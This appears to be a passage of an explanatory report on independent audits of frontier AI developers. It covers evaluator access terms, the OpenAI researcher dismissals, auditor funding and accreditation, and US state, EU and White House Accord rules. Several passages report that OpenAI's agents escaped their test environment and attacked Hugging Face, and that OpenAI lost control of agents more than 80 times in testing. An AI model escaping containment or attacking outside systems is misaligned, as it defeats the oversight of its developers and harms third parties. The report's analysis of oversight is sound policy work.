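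OpenAI has given outside evaluators different terms. Between July 21 and August 11, one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research examined its system for monitoring AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose any redactions. They also hadn't verified that OpenAI's repairs worked. Apollo Research obtained better terms in November, which allow it to explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

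OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This is reasonable for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. Without a deadline, though, the company could delay publication of an embarrassing finding by leaving the problem unfixed. Security researchers often set a limit, such as 90 days, after which they publish anyway.

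Even narrow redactions can weaken a report. For its four-company study, METR let each company approve which of its non-public information could appear. A company with that power can leave a critical conclusion in place but remove the evidence that would convince a skeptical reader.

Companies can also influence a report by deciding who can work on it. Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI, notes that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of an assessment team. In a post quoted by Boise State Public Radio, OpenAI's Lama Ahmad defended the program as giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use." Both descriptions can be accurate, because a company can give extensive access to people it has approved.

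### The OpenAI dismissals

Auditors also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On October 1, 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three researchers for mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures," according to AFP's *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. The three were Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and both linked their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators.

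The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account. OpenAI suspected the three researchers of leaking details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at Redwood Research and was one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Security staff asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Greenblatt. OpenAI fired all three a week later.

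Korbak said OpenAI told him he had breached its trust by dealing with a third party "through unsanctioned channels." The company had assigned him to work with the investigators, and he had used its internal Slack and Signal to talk to Greenblatt. Balesni said OpenAI had authorized him to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt. Wang said OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She said she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it.

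OpenAI said it did not fire anyone for raising safety concerns. It said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings. All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to reporters. Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the three allegedly shared.

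Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), but METR was still among the assessors OpenAI announced in November. The firings may have a more lasting effect on other employees. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties, although he is not a neutral witness. Even a justified dismissal could have this effect if staff don't know which conversations the company allows.

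On October 29, twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives asked OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they also asked what the three fired employees had shared, with whom, and why it was grounds for dismissal. They wanted answers by November 13.

Written rules could prevent some of these disputes. Anthropic has told its staff to share information with METR except in listed categories, such as model designs. Under a rule like that, the tester who wanted a larger budget for M's hacking test would know in advance what she could tell the auditor. She would also need a confidential way to say it.

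### Changing who pays and who chooses

With pooled payment, every developer pays into a fund that pays the auditors. Four AAL-2 audits a year at each of six developers would cost at least $24 million, which companies this large could easily afford. Pooling means that M's developer no longer pays its auditor directly. But if the developers run the fund together, auditors may become reluctant to upset the industry as a whole. Government funding avoids that problem but makes auditors dependent on budgets set by politicians.

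An insurer could also pay for the audit. It would want an accurate answer because it loses money if M causes more damage than expected. However, it has little financial reason to investigate harm that its policy doesn't cover.

Pooled payment achieves much less if the developer still chooses the auditor. A neutral body could instead draw one at random from a list of qualified firms, with the developer allowed to object only to a specific conflict of interest. But so few organizations can test a frontier model that the list might contain two or three names. Changing auditors often would also waste time, since each new one has to learn how the company works. A fixed term of several years, which the developer can't end early, would preserve the auditor's knowledge and remove the threat of losing the next contract.

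### Limits on revenue and job changes

The international ethics code for accountants limits dependence on one client by requiring extra safeguards if a major client, such as a listed company, provides more than 15 percent of a firm's fees for two years in a row. This rule would be hard to apply to a specialist AI auditor, because a firm that worked only for five developers and earned the same from each would get 20 percent of its fees from each one.

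A firm-wide limit on revenue from one client can also miss how much individual partners depend on that client. Enron provided less than 1 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue but was far more important to the partners who handled its account. An AI auditor should also check that nobody's pay or promotion depends on keeping one developer happy.

The prospect of a job at an AI company can compromise an auditor as easily as the prospect of another contract. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between AI companies and auditors, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes such periods in its protocols. But the field is small, and people often make these moves. Balesni, for example, came to OpenAI from Apollo Research, and Korbak came from the UK AI Security Institute. A long ban on all such moves would make it harder for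 auditors to hire people who know how frontier companies work. A narrower rule could let a former OpenAI employee audit Google immediately but require a wait before auditing OpenAI.

### Accreditation and a supervisor

Accreditation means that a recognized body confirms an auditor's competence and can withdraw its approval. Brundage and colleagues propose several grades of accreditation, with separate endorsements for specialties. A firm might then qualify to test M's hacking ability but not to judge whether the safety committee works.

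Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that without agreed qualifications and rules on conflicts of interest, two developers could both fulfill a promise of independent assessment, but with very different levels of rigor. Her company sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from such rules, but the argument is sound. California has already created a registry of AI auditors. Still, Andersen and EY were licensed, so accreditation isn't enough to make auditors independent. The threat to withdraw accreditation may also not be credible if only two firms can do the work.

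Someone therefore has to inspect the audits. After Enron, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets standards for auditors of listed companies, examines samples of their work and can fine or ban them. It is a private nonprofit, but a government agency appoints its members and approves its rules and budget. Listed companies and brokers provide most of its money through levies.

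The board's inspectors found that in about 46 percent of the audits they examined in 2023, the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The rate for all audits is probably lower, because the inspectors choose many audits that look risky. Even so, the result shows that licensed auditors often do inadequate work and that a supervisor can discover it.

Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI, and want the government to give final approval to its standards. In M's case, inspectors from this body could read the auditor's notes, rerun some of the hacking tests and ask whether anyone had softened a finding between the first draft and the published report. They would need nearly as much access and expertise as the auditor to do this.

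The supervisor also needs rules on its staff leaving to work for the auditors it oversees. In 2019, the accounting firm KPMG paid a $50 million penalty after it hired former employees of the accounting board and they helped it learn in advance which of its audits the board planned to inspect.

### Public agencies or private auditors

*Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares auditing in nine settings, including aviation, finance and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. It finds that public bodies tend to do more of the auditing where failures could harm many outsiders, risks are uncertain, checks are expensive and the information is sensitive. They also tend to do more where a few companies dominate the market, since a government office then needs less flexibility to keep up with demand.

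Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should be directly involved in safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that require gray- or white-box access. An agency's staff can hold security clearances, and the agency doesn't need the company to hire it again. Private firms could handle governance audits, security audits and black-box tests under public oversight. The main cost is staff. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction like the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of people, though they call their figures rough.

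Their evidence shows how governments have divided the work, but not which division produces the best audits. They assume that a system works well when the type of auditor suits the industry's risks. Aviation is one of their examples of heavy public involvement, yet the regulator relied on Boeing's employees in the case of the 737 MAX, which is a reason for caution about that assumption.

Brundage and colleagues have doubts about government capacity and favor a market of private auditors, both commercial and nonprofit. They also want public supervision, so the two proposals overlap a good deal and differ mainly over who should do the most sensitive technical work.

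Several organizations can share that work. Stein and colleagues separate designing an audit's methods, collecting the evidence and judging it. For M, private specialists might design the simulated break-in, a government institute could run it on the version without safeguards, and a private auditor could check the committee's approval. This would keep the most dangerous version of M away from outside companies and reserve scarce government experts for the work that most needs them.

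A public agency can have conflicts of interest too. A government that wants its country's AI companies to beat foreign rivals may not welcome a report that delays a release. And an agency that can test M only with the developer's permission has some of a private auditor's reasons to avoid offending the company. Stein and colleagues therefore want public auditors to have extensive access to models and facilities. A developer may refuse that access unless the law requires it.

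## What laws and voluntary agreements require

Illinois is the only US state that requires frontier AI developers to hire an outside auditor, and the requirement begins in 2028. California and New York require developers to disclose how they manage risk. In the European Union, several large developers have signed a code that calls for outside tests of their riskiest models, and the European Commission can examine models itself.

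### Which models the laws cover

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor approved in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its heaviest duties apply to frontier model developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois law closely follows the definitions and thresholds of SB 53 and of New York's amended RAISE Act.

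M's training took 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This is less than half the threshold in the three states, so M would not count as a frontier model in any of them, but it is almost five times the EU's threshold of 10^25.

The compute figure in the release statement therefore helps decide which laws apply. M's cluster would have needed about 145 days at 40 percent utilization to pass 10^26 FLOP, so a developer that trained for five months but claimed 90 days could wrongly avoid the state laws. The Illinois audit can't prevent this because it begins only after a developer qualifies.

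Suppose the developer trains a larger successor, M2, with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and makes the same release statement about it. The state laws cover M2, but they mainly address catastrophic risk. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. An attack that cost one hospital $100 million would not meet this definition.

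The incident must also be of a kind the law lists. In California's version, a cyberattack counts if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. A break-in by M2 without human help, which is the model's danger threshold, fits that description. An attack in which a criminal directed each step and used M2 as an assistant might not.

### California and New York require disclosure

Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's danger thresholds, safeguards, protection of model weights and internal governance. It must also describe how the company uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, but the law doesn't set a minimum for outside assessment.

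Before releasing M2, the developer would publish a report summarizing its assessment of catastrophic risk and describing the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It would also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. If the developer knew that M2's test budget was too small to show much, its claim that M2 "stayed below our danger threshold" could break the law. But someone would have to discover the problem first. The law protects employees who report such problems, but it doesn't require an auditor to look for them.

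*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the law as relying on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. It also says that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models. So far, the law has done more to establish company risk management and disclosure than government verification.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar to SB 53 and doesn't require an audit either, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

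### Illinois requires a yearly audit

The audit requirement in Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The state's House passed the bill 110 to 0 and its Senate passed it 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The governor signed it in July 2026.

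These developers have to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify, if that is later. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, explains that the developer has to provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published. It can impose security and confidentiality rules on the auditor. The audit report has to cover:

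- whether the developer substantially complied with the law
- any material deviations, with recommended improvements
- the developer's internal controls
- the auditor's methods and how it handles conflicts of interest

The developer publishes only a high-level summary, within 30 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

The auditor checks whether the company complies with the Act's requirements for safety frameworks. The Act specifies which subjects a framework must address, such as cybersecurity and internal use of models, but the company writes the framework and chooses its own danger thresholds. An auditor could discover that the company had sold M2 before meeting a condition of its approval, as happened with M. If the framework didn't set a minimum test budget, the auditor would have a weaker basis for objecting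 to a small one.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the audit must follow generally accepted auditing standards. Such standards cover how auditors plan their work, gather evidence and report, but not how hard a model should be to misuse. But the auditor also has a duty to recommend improvements, which gives it some room to criticize a weak framework.

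The phrase "all materials reasonably necessary" could also cause disputes. Test logs and committee minutes clearly qualify, but an auditor who wants to run M2 without its safeguards may have to argue that a model is a "material" and that checking compliance requires new tests. The audit will therefore probably be strongest on governance. It can cover the security of M2's weights, because the framework has to address cybersecurity, but the Act doesn't specifically require compute accounting.

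Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, by seeking civil penalties. A critical audit doesn't automatically block a release, though it could give the attorney general a reason to investigate. Federal rules could eventually replace the audit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes a process in which the state designates equivalent or stricter federal requirements, and companies can then satisfy the corresponding state rules by complying with those.

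### California regulates the auditors

On September 9, 2026, California's governor signed two laws about who may audit AI companies. Neither makes a developer hire an auditor.

SB 813 gives a state agency until January 2028 to develop criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognizes as experts in assessing AI risks. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets these organizations charge the companies they assess market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending organizations that misrepresent their work or have conflicts of interest. The law doesn't require anyone to undergo an audit.

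Lawmakers weakened SB 813 considerably before passing it. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early version would have required courts in injury lawsuits to presume that developers of certified models had taken reasonable care, unless the other side proved otherwise. That would have given companies a strong reason to get certified, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Under the final law, an audit is relevant but not conclusive evidence in such lawsuits.

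Another draft called for two sets of standards, one for meeting California's legal requirements and one for substantially exceeding them, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law instead has the agency consider existing standards when deciding who qualifies as an auditor. An auditor therefore can't use the law to determine where M2's danger threshold should be.

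AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors. From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the state. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) defines this as an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. A review of whether M2's developer followed its framework under SB 53 would probably count, but a test of M2's hacking ability alone might not.

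Registered auditors can't review their own work, and individual auditors can't seek a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version banned them from taking one for 12 months afterward, but lawmakers removed that rule. The audit report must list any important gaps in the evidence or access the auditor received. It goes to the audited company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, but it first gets a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision.

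The first Illinois audits will start a year before California's registration rule for auditors applies. So in 2028, a Californian developer could meet Illinois's audit requirement with an auditor that has never registered in California.

Other governments are considering similar rules. DLA Piper (2026) reports that Virginia has ordered a study of independent verification organizations, and that two members of Congress, one from each party, released a draft "Great American AI Act." The draft would require large developers to hire federally licensed auditors. MLex (2026) described federal AI legislation as stalled in September, when neither the draft nor the FRONTIER Act, a separate federal bill, had become law.

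### The EU can test models itself

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has this risk if the compute used to train it exceeds a threshold. If M's developer offers M in Europe, Article 55 requires it to evaluate M with state-of-the-art methods, try to make it misbehave, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect M and the hardware it runs on. The developer can do all of this without an outside auditor under the article.

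The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, requires more. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Those that don't sign, such as Meta, have to show compliance another way.

Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, with two exceptions. They can skip the outside test if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if they started looking early and found no qualified evaluator, for example after a public call lasting 20 working days. In the second case, they must allow for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Because qualified evaluators are so scarce, companies may well use the second exception.

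These evaluators examine the model rather than the whole company. On governance, the Code separately asks companies to assign responsibility for risk and to give their boards assurance that risk management works, with outside help where appropriate. Each company sets its own limits for acceptable risk but has to explain them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The company also has to send the AI Office a report on each model that includes any available outside evaluations or explains why there were none. The public gets summaries at most, and only where they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

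On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, including the developer's record of how much compute it used. If the documents aren't enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model or appoint independent experts to test it. It can ask for access through the developer's interface or by other technical means, including source code.

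The Commission can do more than check a company against its own framework. It can judge for itself whether a model is too risky, and it can ask the developer to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

However, the Act doesn't schedule regular Commission tests of every model. M could stay on the market for years without a Commission test, and the Commission might never check whether M's reported compute figure is right.

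### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised four layers of oversight: internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, outside assessments, and an independent board committee that receives the findings.

For the third layer, each company agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. This assessor checks whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended. If M2's developer designed a monitor to check one session in 1,000, and the monitor does so, the assessor could truthfully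 report that it operates as intended, even if that is too few sessions.

The controls cover training as well as deployment, so an assessor could examine a model before release. But the four commitments don't set how often assessments must happen or require companies to publish them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method. The companies plan to meet to develop standards.

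The Accord has no legal force. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. The Accord's text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law later.

Desai complained that the Accord sets no auditor qualifications or conflict-of-interest rules. The Accord also doesn't define independence, so a firm could, for example, help design a company's safety controls and then assess them. California's AB 1405 will forbid this in covered audits from 2029, but the Accord leaves the decision to the companies.

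The promise has had some effect. OpenAI said its November agreements with four outside assessors support its commitments under the Accord, ITPro reports. But OpenAI was under heavy political pressure after the Hugging Face attack, so it might have made similar agreements without the promise.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The suit alleges that OpenAI developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices. It claims public nuisance and violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law, both under law much older than the laws on frontier AI. Bonta also said that, before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped their test environment (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

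OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that no court has ruled on the allegations.

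The state began collecting evidence before it sued. In October, Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information that a court can enforce. If M2's developer refuses to hand over an email, a state investigator can ask a judge to order the company to produce it, but an auditor working under a contract can only report the refusal or quit.

An investigator also doesn't have to negotiate the scope with the company. The outside researchers who studied the Hugging Face attack had agreed with OpenAI not to examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. The state's complaint does address this, and says OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI supplied that number, possibly voluntarily, so even a state investigation can depend on the company's own account. But lying to an investigator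 can carry legal penalties that lying to a contractor may not.

Compulsory investigations usually start after something has gone wrong. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and the subpoena came about three months later. An auditor can look for weak isolation before any agent escapes, and doesn't need to suspect that the company broke the law.

The investigation also has a different aim from an audit. Bonta's lawyers need evidence that OpenAI violated particular laws, but they don't have to determine how safe its models are overall. A court could dismiss the case without finding that OpenAI's safeguards are good. Employees may speak less freely to investigators than to auditors, because their answers could be used against them or the company in court.

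A court can impose consequences that an auditor can't. California wants the court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that the changes would include monitoring systems and secure test environments. The state also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted the 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe only $200,000. The court could count violations differently, but the changes would probably matter more to OpenAI than the fines.

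Audits could also make later investigations easier. AB 1405 requires registered auditors to keep the documents supporting their results for at least ten years. If M2 caused serious harm in 2031, investigators could seek the auditor's evidence from 2029 and compare it with what the developer told the public.

### Comparing the rules

The table shows who each law or agreement covers and whether it requires an outside audit. None specifically requires an outsider to check a developer's computing hardware against its declared training runs.

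| Instrument | Who is covered | Outside check | Standard used | Areas it reaches | What becomes public | If someone breaks the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with a model above 10^26 FLOP and over $500 million in revenue | Yearly audit required from 2028 | The Act and the company's own framework | Mainly governance; models and weight security through the framework | Summary of the audit | Civil penalties |
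| California SB 53 | Same thresholds | No audit required; company discloses any outside role | The company's own framework | Governance, models and weight security, through disclosure | Framework; a report on each new model | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Similar thresholds | No audit required | The company's own framework | Same as SB 53 | Framework; a report on each new model | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
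| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors | Audits permitted; registration required for some from 2029 | Recognized industry standards, where they exist | Depends on the audit | Details about auditors; not their audit reports | Loss of state designation or registration |
| EU AI Act | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | No routine audit; Commission may test models since August 2026 | The Act's duties and state-of-the-art methods | Models; security of hardware; compute figures on paper | Summary of training data | Fines up to 3% of revenue or €15 million; possible withdrawal of the model |
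| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign | Outside model tests required, with two exceptions | The Code's methods and the company's own risk limits | Models, governance and security | Summaries, where needed | The Commission can enforce the underlying Act |
| White House Accord | Six companies | Outside assessment promised, with no schedule | Whether controls work "as intended" | Models and governance | Nothing required | No legal penalty under the Accord |
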